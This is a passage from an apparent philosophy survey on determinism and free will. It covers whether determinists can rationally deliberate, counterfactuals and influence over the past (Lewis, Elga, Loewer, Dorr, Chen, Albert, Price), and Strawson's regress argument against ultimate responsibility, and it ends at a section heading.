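Kant held that a rational being can act only "under the idea of freedom". On a modest reading, this means Mara cannot replace the question of what to do with the question of what she will do. She has to decide what to do by weighing reasons, and determinism doesn't prevent that.

Many philosophers defend a stronger claim. Richard Taylor and Hector-Neri Castañeda held that someone who deliberates must assume that nothing has yet determined her choice. Van Inwagen thinks she must believe that she can do each of the things she is considering. If he is also right that determinism removes this ability, a clear-headed determinist contradicts herself whenever she makes up her mind. Determinism would then make a considerable difference to someone deciding, because she could not believe it and deliberate rationally, that is, without inconsistent beliefs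 that bear on the decision.

Van Inwagen supports his claim with an example. A man is in a room with two doors and believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he doesn't know which is which. It seems he cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. Dana Nelkin adds that he can deliberate about which handle to try. If determinism is true and leaves people only one option, a determinist seems to be in the same position, because she believes that all her options but one are closed and doesn't know which one is open.

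Kapitan replies that determinists need not believe of any *particular* option that it is closed. A determinist believes that whatever she does is determined, without believing that running is determined or that staying in bed is. In his example, Nadia is in an ice cream shop with 32 flavours. An astrologer has convinced her that it is already determined that she won't choose one particular flavour, but hasn't told her which. It would be absurd if this meant she had to go without ice cream. She still knows what she likes, and she will get a flavour only by choosing it.

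On Kapitan's account, Nadia regards a flavour as an open option if she makes two assumptions about it. The first is that she would order it if and only if she chose to. The second is that nothing she believes settles whether she will order it. She doesn't deliberate about chocolate because she doesn't make the second assumption about it. She could order it if she chose to, but she believes that her dislike of it and the rash it gives her will cause her not to choose it. The man with two doors doesn't make the first assumption about both doors, because he believes that one would stay shut even if he chose to leave by it.

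Nelkin's account also centers on deliberation. It requires deliberators to see their deliberation as what explains why one option comes about and not another. The lock explains why the man leaves by one door and not the other, so his deliberation cannot. Mara's deliberation can explain why she runs instead of staying in bed, even if earlier causes explain her deliberation.

Derk Pereboom, who denies that people have the free will needed for moral responsibility, combines epistemic openness with efficacy. His openness condition is that Mara is neither certain that she will run nor certain that she won't, and doesn't believe that running conflicts with anything she treats as settled. The same must be true of staying in bed. His efficacy condition is that she believes that if her deliberation led her to judge running best, then under normal conditions she would run as a result, and similarly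 for staying in bed.

Mara can satisfy both conditions while believing in determinism. Only one of the two judgements will occur, but she can believe that either would lead to the corresponding action. Similarly, someone who will press only one of two light switches can know that both work.

Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, also offers a simpler proof, which is that he deliberated that morning about what to wear while believing in determinism. This shows that a determinist can deliberate, which few people doubt, but his opponents will say he did so inconsistently. Levy (2006), in *Determinist deliberations*, argues that defenders of this view should also show that a determinist can deliberate without great psychological strain, and offers a case intended to show this. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* goes further and rejects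 the claim that deliberators must believe they can perform the acts they are considering, even when that claim is neutral about determinism.

### Deciding to do what one thinks one cannot do

Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, argues that philosophers should ask whether someone can deliberate while believing that she has no leeway, rather than while believing in determinism. A determinist who is also a compatibilist may think that she can run and that she can stay in bed. These beliefs are consistent with her deliberating, and they may be reasonable even if compatibilism is false. The difficult case is someone who believes that she has no leeway, as many hard determinists do.

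Chevarie-Cossette thinks someone who denies that anyone has leeway cannot decide in a fully rational way. There is something wrong with "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot", because decisions are for making plans, and a plan to do what you think you cannot do is no good. Skye, for example, holds this view and is choosing between a run and a swim. She believes she cannot do one of them, though she does not know which. Once she has decided to run, she expects to run and can infer that she is able to. But for a moment she has decided on something that, for all she believes, she cannot do. That moment may last much longer if she doubts her resolve. She might decide to visit her mother in two weeks and suspect for a week that she won't go, and therefore that she can't.

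Skye could answer that when she deliberates, "I can" means only "I would if I decided to". Chevarie-Cossette replies that in this sense people often can do otherwise, so she should stop denying that they have leeway. He thinks it would be ad hoc for her to use one sense of "can" when she deliberates and another when she discusses freedom. This seems too strict. As List pointed out, what people can do depends on which facts we hold fixed. Skye can run given her health and the time of day, and those are the facts she needs for planning. She can consistently add that she may be unable to run given the complete state of the world in 1900. Chevarie-Cossette's argument shows that she must explain what she means by "can", which is less serious than being unable to decide rationally.

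### Betty and the neuroscientists

Cohen's example in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation* is meant to refute all these accounts. Betty has to press one of two buttons. The left one gives her $1,000 and the right one gives the money to Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to decide which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will make her slightly more selfish, so that she presses left, or slightly less selfish, so that she presses right. She does not know which. Cohen argues that Betty satisfies both Pereboom's and Kapitan's conditions but cannot rationally deliberate.

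He then changes the story in stages. In the second version, Betty believes that neuroscientists programmed her at the beginning of her life to press one of the buttons. In the third, she believes that her community's training determined how she reasons. In the fourth, she believes in determinism. Cohen sees no relevant difference between each version and the next, so he concludes that if Betty cannot deliberate rationally in the first, she cannot in the last. The argument is modeled on Pereboom's better-known argument about manipulation and moral responsibility.

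Cohen uses a principle about causal influence to show that Betty cannot rationally deliberate in the first version. Suppose you believe that someone else will do either something that would guarantee an event or something that would prevent it, and that you cannot influence which they do. Then you cannot rationally deliberate about whether to let the event happen. In Cohen's example, Alex is watching billiards on television. The next shot will pocket one of two balls depending on its direction, and Alex obviously cannot deliberate about which ball goes in.

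Caruso replies that nothing Alex decides affects the balls, whereas Betty presses a button because she decides to. Caruso holds that people can rationally deliberate about an outcome if its causes pass through their own decision, and that Betty can therefore do so in all four versions. Cohen anticipates this exception for the deliberator's own decisions and calls it ad hoc.

Caruso seems right about the principle. Cohen thinks it does not matter whether the outside cause is a person, so we could replace the neuroscientists with the state of the world at 6:00. The principle would then directly imply that determinists cannot rationally deliberate. The billiards example cannot justify a principle that strong, because Alex has no influence over the shot and also makes no decision that affects the balls. Either fact could explain why he has nothing to deliberate about.

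But Caruso is less convincing about the first version. Cohen stipulates that the neuroscientists leave Betty's judgement alone and that she will press the button they have chosen whatever she judges best. Even if she concludes that Oxfam should have the money, she will press left if they have made her more selfish. She believes all this, so she has no practical reason to work out which button is better. Cohen says people can deliberate even when they know they may not act on their judgement. In his example, Brian is supervising a children's party and considering whether to help a friend move furniture afterwards, although he knows he may be too tired and selfish to go. However, Brian thinks that judging it best to help would make him more likely to help, while Betty believes her judgement won't affect which button she presses.

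Mara, a determinist on an ordinary morning, is like Brian. She believes that earlier causes fixed her judgement, but also that she will probably act on it. If this second belief is the relevant difference, Betty's problem in the first version does not arise under ordinary determinism, and the explanation does not depend on whether anyone intended to control her.

Widerker (2019) raises a related objection in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, arguing that Pereboom cannot explain how a case in which it would be irrational to deliberate differs from one in which determinists supposedly can deliberate rationally. The difficulty lies in the wording of the efficacy condition. If "normal conditions" are ones in which doors open, the man with two doors wrongly satisfies the condition. If we replace "normal" with "actual", he fails it, but so does someone like Brian, who knows he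 may not act on his judgement. If we require only that the agent *might* do what he judges best, Brian passes, but so does the man, since either door might be the unlocked one.

People cannot rationally deliberate among options if they believe that judging one of them best would make no difference to whether they did it. The man believes this about the locked door, whichever it is, and Betty believes it about both buttons. Brian and Mara do not believe it about any of their options. An incompatibilist may ask why it matters whether a lock or the distant past has closed an option. It matters because the lock would keep the door shut even if the man judged that door best, whereas Mara would have run if she had judged running best.

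### Not knowing the outcome and having a choice

All this may seem irrelevant to whether Mara has a choice, because not knowing what you will do is different from being able to do more than one thing. If someone has locked Mara's bedroom door without telling her, she can still spend ten minutes deciding whether to go out. She satisfies both of Pereboom's conditions, because she isn't certain what she will do and believes that her judgement will take effect. But she cannot leave the room, so epistemic openness is not a kind of leeway.

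Ignorance does not seem necessary for having a choice either. Lloyd's wife knew what he would order. If he had known it too, he would have had less to think about, but he would still have had a choice of lunch.

The charge is therefore correct as an objection to the claim that epistemic openness *is* freedom, but Pereboom and Caruso do not make that claim. They think that determinists can deliberate rationally and that determinism rules out the free will people need to deserve blame. Caruso says that deliberation requires only that the causes of an action pass through the person's decision, while deserving blame requires the person to be the action's source in a stronger sense. Compatibilists and hard determinists can therefore agree that Mara still has to decide, but disagree about whether she is free when she does.

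The claim that determinism makes no difference has exceptions. If Mara were deciding whether to punish a friend for letting her down, and thought that nobody deserves punishment for what they could not avoid, her belief in determinism would give her a reason not to. Detailed knowledge could also matter. Swenson's James knows that raising his hand goes with a large donation to famine relief, and it would be strange for him to ignore this. But the general belief that something has already fixed her choice gives Mara no more reason to run than to stay in bed, so she still has to weigh the puddles and the warm bed against the race in May.

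## Whether we can affect the future but not the past

When Mara weighs the puddles against the race in May, she treats the race, but not last night's rain, as something she can still affect. The consequence argument runs from the belief that we can't influence the past to the conclusion that we can't influence the future either. Compatibilists need to preserve our influence over the future, which is difficult because under time-symmetric deterministic laws, any difference in what Mara does at 7:00 requires differences at every other time, both earlier and later.

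One solution is to define causes as coming before their effects. Vihvelin (2023), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and the Possibility of Time Travel*, advises compatibilists against this. Most philosophers who have studied time travel think that travel into the past is at least possible in principle, and the traveller's arrival would come before its cause. The definition would also not explain why we can affect the future but not the past.

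David Lewis tried to use counterfactuals to explain why we can affect the future but not the past. After Mara has gone running, it sounds true that her shoes would be dry if she had stayed in bed, but false that it would not have rained. Lewis wanted a theory of counterfactuals that gives these results without referring to past or future.

### Small miracles

Suppose instead that Mara stays in bed and that determinism is true. If she had got up, either the past or the laws would have been different. Lewis held that the laws would have been different. On his account, a few extra neurons would have fired in her brain shortly before 7:00, contrary to the actual laws, and everything after that would have obeyed those laws. He called such an event a small miracle. It conflicts with the laws of our world, but not with those of the possible world in which it happens.

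This seems to give Mara the power to break laws of nature, so Lewis distinguished two senses of being able to break a law. In the strong sense, people can break a law if they can do something that would itself violate it or would cause a violation, such as throwing a stone faster than light. In the weak sense, they need only be able to do something such that, if they did it, some event would have violated a law. Lewis thought compatibilists are committed only to the weak ability. Mara's getting up would not violate any law, and it would not cause the extra neurons to fire, because they would fire first and help cause her to get up.

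Lewis concluded that the consequence argument relies on an ambiguity between the two senses. If the assumption is only that nobody can cause a violation of a law, it is true, but it doesn't follow that Mara can't get up. If the assumption is that nobody can do anything that would require a violation, the conclusion follows, but a compatibilist can reject the assumption. Vihvelin agrees about the ambiguity but thinks Lewis chose his words badly, because "break" is a causal verb and some readers took him to mean that people have a weak magical power.

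The reply depends on Lewis's claim that the laws would have been different while the past stayed the same. He based this claim on a theory in which "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible worlds most like ours where A happens. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that it seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. The theory seems to make this false, because a world in which he presses the button and a wire fails is much more like ours than a world destroyed by war.

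Lewis answered that only certain similarities matter. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread miracles, the second is to match the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is to avoid small miracles. A small miracle just before Nixon presses the button allows an exact match with the whole past until then. A second small miracle could stop the missiles, but it would not make the future match exactly, because pressing the button leaves traces, such as Nixon's memory of it and the light leaving the room. Removing them all would take an enormous miracle. Lewis thought events typically leave many traces afterwards but few beforehand, so departing from actual history takes a much smaller miracle than rejoining it.

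### The egg that never had a shell

Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, shows that rejoining actual history can take as small a miracle as diverging from it. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. Lewis would expect a world in which she never cracks the egg, but which matches ours exactly from 8:05 onwards, to need a huge miracle to produce the cooked egg, Gretta's memory of cracking it and the neighbour's videotape of her doing so.

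Elga starts with the state of the world at 8:05 and imagines reversing the velocity of every particle. Under time-symmetric laws, the next five minutes would look like the previous five played backwards. The egg would give up its heat to the pan and uncook, while vibrations in the pan and sound waves in the air converged on it and threw it up into its shell. The particles' motions would have to be extraordinarily well coordinated for this to happen. If a few molecules in the pan were in slightly different places, they would hit their neighbours differently, the disturbance would spread, and the waves would never form. The egg would stay in the pan, cool down and eventually rot.

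If we reverse the film again, we get a lawful past in which Gretta never cracked the egg and which leads to a state at 8:05 that differs from the actual one only in the positions of those few molecules. In this past, the egg began long ago as a puddle of slime in the pan, gradually became less rotten, and warmed up in time for 8:05. Gretta's memory and the videotape came about in equally bizarre ways. A miracle that moves a few molecules at 8:05 then joins this past to the actual future. The resulting world is full of false traces of the cracking before the miracle, whereas Lewis had assumed that a world without the cracking would contain none.

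The slime world matches our whole future with only one small miracle, so Lewis's ranking gives no reason to prefer a world that matches our past. Apart from that miracle, the slime world obeys all the laws of motion. It seems absurd because eggs don't un-rot, but Lewis's ranking doesn't count un-rotting against a world. Elga says the same problem arises for breaking glasses, popping balloons and milk mixing into coffee.

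Vihvelin rejects the ranking for a different reason, using Michael Tooley's story about two time machines. The machine on Earth would travel a year into the future, land on Mars, drain the fuel from the machine there and flip its switch to "on". The Mars machine would travel a year into the past and do the same on Earth. Neither ever leaves. It seems true that if someone had switched on the Earth machine, the Mars machine would have ended up without fuel, and that if someone had switched on the Mars machine, the Earth machine would have ended up without fuel. But either journey would leave both switches on. Lewis's ranking must count one journey as more similar to actual history, which makes one of the two statements false. If time travel is possible, no single ranking for all times can be right.

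### Entropy and the Past Hypothesis

Eggs don't un-rot for the same reason that ice cubes don't grow in warm water. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system almost never decreases. The entropy of a macrostate depends on how many microstates would produce it. Suppose a box contains ten gas molecules, each of which can be in the left or right half. There is only one way for all ten to be on the left, but 252 ways for five to be on each side. If the molecules start on the left and move around, they will very probably spread out, and in a real gas the imbalance is vastly greater. In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann used this reasoning to explain the second law. Almost all the microstates compatible with an ice cube in warm water lead to a smaller ice cube.

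In *Counterfactuals and the second law*, Loewer points out that this explanation also applies backwards in time. Almost all the microstates compatible with a half-melted ice cube come from a past with higher entropy, so the same reasoning implies that the cube almost certainly formed by itself in lukewarm water and that Gretta's egg probably never had a shell.

Loewer and the philosopher David Albert avoid this result by adding two assumptions to the laws of motion. The first, the Past Hypothesis, is that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy, which fits what cosmologists believe about the early universe. The second is that all the microstates compatible with that beginning are equally likely. They call the laws and the two assumptions together the "Mentaculus". The Mentaculus makes it overwhelmingly probable that entropy increases away from the beginning, so ice cubes were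 larger in the past and will be smaller in the future.

The laws of motion are still time-symmetric in this theory. The asymmetry comes from requiring low entropy at one end of time and nothing similar at the other. Loewer denies that this requirement presupposes a distinction between past and future. It describes one end of the universe's history, and that end can be called the "past" only if the theory can explain why our records are of events in that direction.

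Loewer treats both assumptions as laws. In Lewis's own theory, the laws of nature are the principles of the system that best combines simplicity with information about the world, and these assumptions add a great deal of information while making the system only slightly less simple. The philosopher Huw Price thinks that such an improbable beginning needs an explanation. Loewer replies that if the Past Hypothesis is a law, the beginning was not improbable. This reply is a little too convenient, but without such an assumption it is hard to see how the second law of thermodynamics could be a law. Loewer calls both assumptions conjectures and admits that much more work would be needed to show that all objective probabilities, including those of coin tosses and natural selection, come from them.

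Adding the Past Hypothesis to Lewis's ranking would count against the slime world, whose past has far too much entropy. But Loewer suspects that some histories begin with low entropy, behave normally for billions of years, and then contain a freak event in which Nixon presses the button and leaves no traces. Such histories would be extremely rare, but in Lewis's theory the truth of a counterfactual depends on the most similar world, however improbable, so a single one would make the wrong counterfactual true. Loewer therefore uses probability instead of similarity.

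### Records

A footprint on a beach is a record of someone walking there. Albert points out that reading it requires assuming that the sand was soft and damp before the walker arrived. He calls this a ready condition. Mara relies on one when she infers from the puddles that it rained, because she assumes that the street was dry when she went to bed. She remembers that it was dry, but trusting her memory requires assumptions about the earlier state of her brain, and so on further back. The Past Hypothesis stops this regress, and Albert calls it "the mother of all ready conditions". There is no corresponding hypothesis about the other end of time, so we don't have records of the future.

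The Past Hypothesis explains how records can be reliable, given that they exist, but it doesn't explain why there are footprints or brains. Without it, puddles and memories would probably have come about by chance.

The present macrostate leaves fewer possibilities open for the past than for the future because the present contains so many records. Given today's macrostate, rain and no rain tomorrow may both be quite probable, but today's puddles make it very improbable that last night was dry. If determinism is true, microscopic histories never branch, so these possibilities are open only at the macroscopic level. Loewer's separation of the two levels resembles List's, but List holds the macroscopic past fixed by definition, whereas Loewer tries to explain why it is nearly fixed.

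### What a decision makes probable

Loewer uses these probabilities to state what would follow from a decision. He assumes that a decision is an event in the brain too small to show up in the macrostate, so the same macrostate can be followed by different decisions. He also assumes that the available decisions are equally likely given the macrostate. His rule is that "if I decided D, the probability of B would be x" is true when

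P(B | M and D) = x.

M is the macrostate of the world at the time of the decision, and P already takes the laws and the Past Hypothesis into account.

We can apply the rule to Mara by assuming that only 1,000 microstates are compatible with the macrostate at 7:00. Half of these microstates lead to each decision, because the two are equally likely.

| | Mara decides to run | Mara decides to stay |
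|---|---|---|
| Microstates | 500 | 500 |
| Her shoes are wet at 7:30 | 475 | 5 |
| It rained last night | 495 | 495 |

If she decided to run, the probability of wet shoes would be 475/500, or 0.95. If she decided to stay in bed, it would be 5/500, or 0.01, since somebody might still knock over a bucket in the hall. The probability that it rained is 495/500, or 0.99, whichever she decides. In the other five cases in each 500, something unusual such as a burst pipe produced the puddles. Her decision therefore greatly changes the probability of wet shoes but not the probability that it rained.

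The rain has the same probability in both columns because M already contains the puddles, the wet leaves and the memories of anyone who was awake. Deciding to run does not change this evidence. M contains no similar evidence about her shoes at 7:30, and small differences in her brain quickly grow into large differences in where she goes.

At the microscopic level, however, her decision correlates with the past. Under two-way deterministic laws, each of the 1,000 microstates at 7:00 comes from a different microstate at 6:00. Of those earlier states, 500 lead to her running and 500 lead to her staying in bed. The probability that the 6:00 state was one of those that lead to running would be 1 if she decided to run and 0 if she decided to stay. So Loewer has to say that if she had decided differently, the past would certainly have been different in some microscopic way.

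Loewer denies that this gives Mara control over the past. To control whether something is so, she needs a correlation between her deciding that it be so and its being so, and good reason to believe in that correlation. She meets both conditions for getting her shoes wet. But she knows of no particle whose position last night is correlated with her decision to run, and Loewer thinks it immensely implausible that she could decide in favour of a particular past microstate and get it. She could describe the 500 states as "the ones that lead to my running", and her running is correlated with those. But under that description she brings about nothing she could want apart from the run.

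### Influence without control

*Strong Determinism* (Chen 2022) explains how Loewer uses this account against the consequence argument. A person has influence over the past, in the relevant sense, if two decisions are possible for them and the past would have been different depending on which they made. Loewer accepts that people have such influence over past microstates, so he rejects the premise that nobody has any influence over the past. He agrees that nobody has influence over the laws.

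The argument's premise that we have no influence over the past has to cover every particle, because only the complete past microstate, together with the laws, entails whether Mara runs or stays. A weaker premise about the *macroscopic* past is not enough, since the rain, the warm bed and everything else that leaves a record could be the same whichever she does. Our ordinary experience of being unable to undo the rain is no evidence for the stronger premise.

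A weakness of this reply is that it assumes Mara can make either decision. Loewer counts a decision as open to her if the macrostate of her brain allows it, and he concedes that her direct control over her decisions may be a fiction if determinism is true. Van Inwagen would say that if she is in one of the 500 states that lead to staying in bed, she can't decide to run. In that case she has only one possible decision and no other to compare it with, so the reply doesn't refute the premise about the past.

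So the Mentaculus weakens the case against Mara's freedom without establishing that she is free. It explains why people find it so obvious that we can't affect the past, and the explanation applies only to events that leave records. Loewer goes further and claims that physics, with some help from philosophy, defeats the consequence argument against freedom. Hoefer used the block universe to reach a similar conclusion about the past. Loewer's version has the advantage of explaining why our influence on the past is too slight to notice or use.

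### Keeping the laws

Lewis and Loewer disagree about whether the laws or the past would have been different if Mara had acted differently. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, argues that the past would have been different. For example, suppose Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law, and the law is true. He debates Nancy, who thinks it has exceptions, in public, and nobody gives him a glass of water. On Lewis's view, if someone had given him one, a small miracle would have happened, the law would have been false, and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. It is very hard to believe that whether Frank is right about the law depends on whether someone gives him a glass of water.

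The corresponding problem for Dorr's own view is much milder. Suppose Lavinia has devoted her career to the claim that the exact state of the early universe, together with the laws, entails that there is no glass of water on her lectern during a particular debate. If someone had put one there, she would have been wrong. But this is not so strange, because she devoted her career to a claim about that lectern. Nobody could state the relevant facts about the early universe directly, since that would take far too many measurements, each to far too many decimal places. A deterministic law, by contrast, may be simple enough for someone to devote a career to it.

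Dorr also uses an example from Arif Ahmed in which Alice has to affirm or deny a deterministic law. She is almost certain the law is true and cares only about speaking the truth. Suppose affirming it would be correct. Then the past and the law together entail that she affirms it, so if she denied it with the same past, the law would be false and her denial would also be correct. If the law is false whatever she does, only denying it would be correct. So denying it looks at least as good in every case and better in some. Someone who believed Lewis's theory and chose whatever would turn out best would therefore deny a law she firmly believed. It seems much more likely that the theory is wrong than that Alice should do this.

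Lewis objected to keeping the laws because small differences grow. A past that differed enough for Nixon to press the button might have to differ enormously a few centuries earlier. Dorr answers that this sensitivity makes it easier to keep the laws. In the deterministic theories that physicists take seriously, a history can stay as close as we like to the actual one for any finite time if it starts close enough. And because tiny differences grow quickly, histories that are almost indistinguishable until 6:59 can contain very different decisions at 7:00. Dorr thinks that in some of them, gusts of air even type out *Hamlet* on a keyboard.

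This also helps Loewer, who needs the past to differ only in ways that nobody would notice. But some events would have required a noticeably different past. A large comet, for example, could not have hit Washington yesterday unless its path had been different for weeks or years beforehand. Deciding whether to get up is more like a spin of a roulette wheel, where a tiny earlier difference could change the outcome. A choice that follows from a firm character trait may be an exception.

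Vihvelin also holds the laws fixed, but lets the recent past differ in more noticeable ways. Her example is a department meeting where she voted yes. If she had voted no, a colleague would have made a better argument beforehand, or she would have remembered something she had forgotten. None of this was under her control, but she thinks she was still able to vote no, since people's use of their abilities always depends partly on circumstances they don't control. That is plausible for a vote, though an incompatibilist will ask whether she could have voted no given the same arguments and memories.

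A common objection to letting the past vary is that it implies backward causation. Dorr notes that Lewis cannot consistently raise this objection, because he also lets the past differ slightly just before the action. If Mara had got up, the extra neurons would have fired beforehand, but her getting up would not have caused this. Everyone therefore has to accept that one event can depend counterfactually on another without being its effect.

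Dorr's argument also raises some difficulty for incompatibilists. They can say that Mara was unable to act differently, but they still have to say what would have been true if she had. If they say the past would have been slightly different, they can't defend the fixity of the past just by saying that the past is over and done with, because that seemed to be an equally good reason to think the past would have been the same. They need a separate reason to think that people can't do what would require a different past.

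### Laws that allow only one history

Loewer's reply requires the laws to permit more than one past, and Chen asks what would happen if they didn't. Ordinary determinism allows many possible histories, as long as no two of them ever share a complete state, whereas *strong* determinism allows exactly one. If strong determinism is true, the laws alone entail everything that ever happens, without any information about how the universe began.

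Under strong determinism, a different past would require different laws. So if the past would have been different had Mara decided to run, the laws would have been different too. Loewer could then no longer say that she has influence over the past but none over the laws. If he still held that she has no influence over the laws, he would have to deny that she has influence over the past. A different future would also require different laws, so he would have to deny that she has influence over the future too.

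Any deterministic theory becomes strongly deterministic if we add the exact initial position and momentum of every particle as a law. Chen doesn't count this, because such a "law" would be far too complicated. His serious example, the Everettian Wentaculus, combines many-worlds quantum mechanics with a simple law that specifies a single initial quantum state. If this theory makes the same predictions as its rivals, we couldn't tell by observation whether our world is strongly deterministic.

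This is a gap in Loewer's account, though perhaps not a serious threat to compatibilism. Strong determinism is a problem for everyone who uses the standard theory of counterfactuals and keeps the laws fixed. If the laws allow only one history, there are no lawful alternatives, so every counterfactual about one is true because it has no counterexample. On a simple counterfactual theory of causation, every event would then cause every other event. Nobody should conclude that Mara's running would fail to get her shoes wet, or that it would cause the Big Bang.

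Chen suggests some repairs. Philosophers could use counterfactuals that suppose different laws, as Lewis already does with his small miracles, or they could consider parts of the universe instead of the whole. In a many-worlds theory, the alternatives could be different branches, with someone like Mara running in one and staying in bed in another. Any of these repairs would probably save ordinary claims about influence. But the first gives up Loewer's principle that the laws would have been the same, and Dorr's examples show how strange the consequences of giving it up can be.

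### Atlantis, a carp and a pianist

Albert's version of the theory faces a different problem. Suppose that Atlantis existed but left no records, and that you have just kept your fingers still. A world almost exactly like ours at present, except that you clicked your fingers, would also contain no records of Atlantis, and most microstates without such records come from pasts without Atlantis. So if you had clicked your fingers, Atlantis would probably not have existed. On a counterfactual theory of causation like Albert's, keeping your fingers still therefore probably caused Atlantis to exist. Albert accepts this but replies that nobody could ever notice, because without records nobody would have reason to believe in Atlantis.

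Stradis (2022) argues in *Backward Causation* that the problem is much more widespread. Lost cities are rare, but many small past events seem to have left no trace, such as a carp splashing in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty. If Albert is right, keeping your fingers still probably caused that splash and countless others.

Loewer's rule avoids this result because it compares two probabilities, whereas Albert's version compares what actually happened with what would probably have happened. Given the present macrostate, the probability that Atlantis existed is very low, and it is the same whether or not you decide to click your fingers, so your decision makes no difference. The same is true of the carp.

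Stradis defends Albert by arguing that records only seem to vanish. The splash makes a wave, the wave startles a dragonfly, and a frog eats the dragonfly. A well-fed frog is weak evidence of a splash, but the traces multiply as they become less reliable, and Stradis thinks that together they keep the probability of the splash close to 1. This is hard to believe when more than a thousand years have passed. Under deterministic laws, the complete microstate preserves the information, but the records in Albert's theory are macroscopic, and much of the information may now be in the motions of individual molecules. Stradis allows that some microscopic events may leave too few records to rule out backward causation.

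Mathias Frisch has an example that is more troublesome for Loewer. A pianist is playing a piece in which the same melody occurs twice, with a different ending each time. She can't remember whether she has played it once or twice, but she knows she always plays the piece correctly. If she plays the first ending, she has almost certainly played the melody once, and if she plays the second, twice. Suppose there is no other record of how often she has played it. Then her decision correlates with a macroscopic fact about the past, and she knows it does, which seems to satisfy Loewer's conditions for control.

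Albert objects that she can't profit from this knowledge. Fernandes replies with a counterexample. An expert swatter swats only when a fly has just passed his face, and he will receive a reward if a recording shows that a fly was there a moment ago. It seems he could earn the reward by swatting.

Stradis answers that there are generally other records. The pianist's reliability must depend on something stored in her brain, and light and air currents probably also carry traces of what she has played. If these belong to the macrostate, the probability that she has played the melody once stays high whichever ending she chooses, and choosing the second ending would just be a mistake. This seems right for most real cases. Stradis grants that backward causation would be likely in a very unusual case with no other records, but says we generally wouldn't know we were in one. The correlation also remains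 if the trace in her brain is too fine to belong to the macrostate.

A better answer may be that neither person could use the correlation on purpose. The pianist's ending reliably matches what she has played because she chooses it out of habit. If she chose the second ending *in order to* have played the melody twice, we would have no reason to expect her choice to match what she had played. Similarly, someone who swats for the reward is no longer responding to the fly.

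### The agent's point of view

This answer is close to Price's view that the difference between cause and effect reflects the perspective of creatures who deliberate. Others can treat Mara's run as evidence about her past, for example that she slept well. Mara can't do this while she is deciding, because she treats the run as depending on her choice. She takes what she already knows as given and asks what would follow from each option. Since she remembers the past and acts towards the future, she regards the past as fixed and the future as open to her influence.

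Price compares the direction of causation to directions like "up", which depend on where somebody stands. People in Norway and New Zealand point in different directions when they point "up", and neither group is mistaken. Similarly, creatures who remembered what we call the future and acted towards what we call the past would think that influence ran the opposite way. Mara can't choose to remember and deliberate as they do, and Price doesn't suggest otherwise, so the past is beyond her influence in every sense that matters to her decisions.

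Albert and Loewer can accept much of this. They would add that the direction of memory needs explaining, and that the Past Hypothesis explains it. In a universe with low entropy at only one end, creatures with reversed memories would be extremely improbable. If entropy were low at both ends, there might be such creatures near the other end, with records of what we call the future. We would then have no good reason to call our direction of influence real and theirs an illusion. But entropy would still increase in opposite directions in the two regions whether or not anyone lived there, so the difference would not depend entirely on the agents.

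Agents are also central to Loewer's theory. His rule starts from decisions, treats the alternatives as open, and assumes that the person controls which one occurs. The physics then explains why these decisions make a difference to wet shoes and not to rain. It doesn't explain why we should begin by treating a decision as open, but Price's account of deliberation offers one explanation.

If Price is right, the consequence argument relies on only half of the deliberator's perspective. Mara treats the past as fixed and her options as open, and both are part of deciding what to do. An incompatibilist who argues from the fixed past that her options are closed needs to explain why the fixed past describes how things really are and the open options don't. One could answer that the past is fixed for everyone, including observers who never decide anything, because it has already happened. Like the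 similar reply to Hoefer, that answer relies on a theory of time, not on physics.

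## Whether a choice is ours when earlier causes fixed our wants

When Mara decides to run, she acts on wants she did not choose that morning. According to a saying attributed to the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, people can do what they will, but they cannot will what they will. Mara can run if she wants to, but she can't make herself want to just by deciding to. So even if she had leeway to choose otherwise, we would have a reason to doubt that she is the source of her choice.

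### Strawson's regress

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, builds a similar thought into an argument that nobody is ever truly responsible for anything. By "true" responsibility he means the kind that would make it at least intelligible that some people justly go to heaven and others to hell. The argument has seven steps:

1. When people act for a reason, they do what they do because of the way they are mentally.
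2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for the way they are mentally, at least in some respects.
3. To be truly responsible for that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. Nobody can make such a choice without already having some preferences, values or ideals to choose by.
5. So they must also be truly responsible for those earlier preferences.
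6. That requires an earlier choice, which they made in the light of still earlier preferences, and so on.
7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so true responsibility is impossible.

None of these steps depends on determinism. If some of Mara's preferences came about by chance, she is no more responsible for them than if her genes and childhood produced them. Robert Kane holds that people partly form their own characters through undetermined struggles, for example between duty and self-interest. Strawson replies that the character someone already has shapes her effort in the struggle, and that whatever chance settles is luck, for which she is not responsible.

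Strawson reports that in fifteen years only two of his students rejected the argument. In the interview *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, he says its conclusion can be proved with complete certainty, but admits that he can't really accept it from day to day.

Compatibilists usually reject step 2. They say that Mara can be responsible for running because of how her action relates to her wants and reasons, even though she did not create herself. Strawson replies that this kind of responsibility could never make punishment ultimately just, and that punishing people for their actions is exactly as just as punishing them for their natural hair colour. The comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that learning an action would hurt someone can change what a person does, whereas no such knowledge changes the colour their hair grows. But it is fair to ask why that difference should matter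 if people didn't choose how they respond to such information.

Common sense doesn't clearly support step 2 either. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that some everyday ideas about responsibility support the demand for self-creation and others contradict it. He points to the debate about moral luck, which concerns cases where factors outside people's control seem to affect how much blame they deserve. Many people would blame a cruel man for his cruelty without asking whether he chose his character, but then hesitate on hearing about his childhood.

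### The standby intervener

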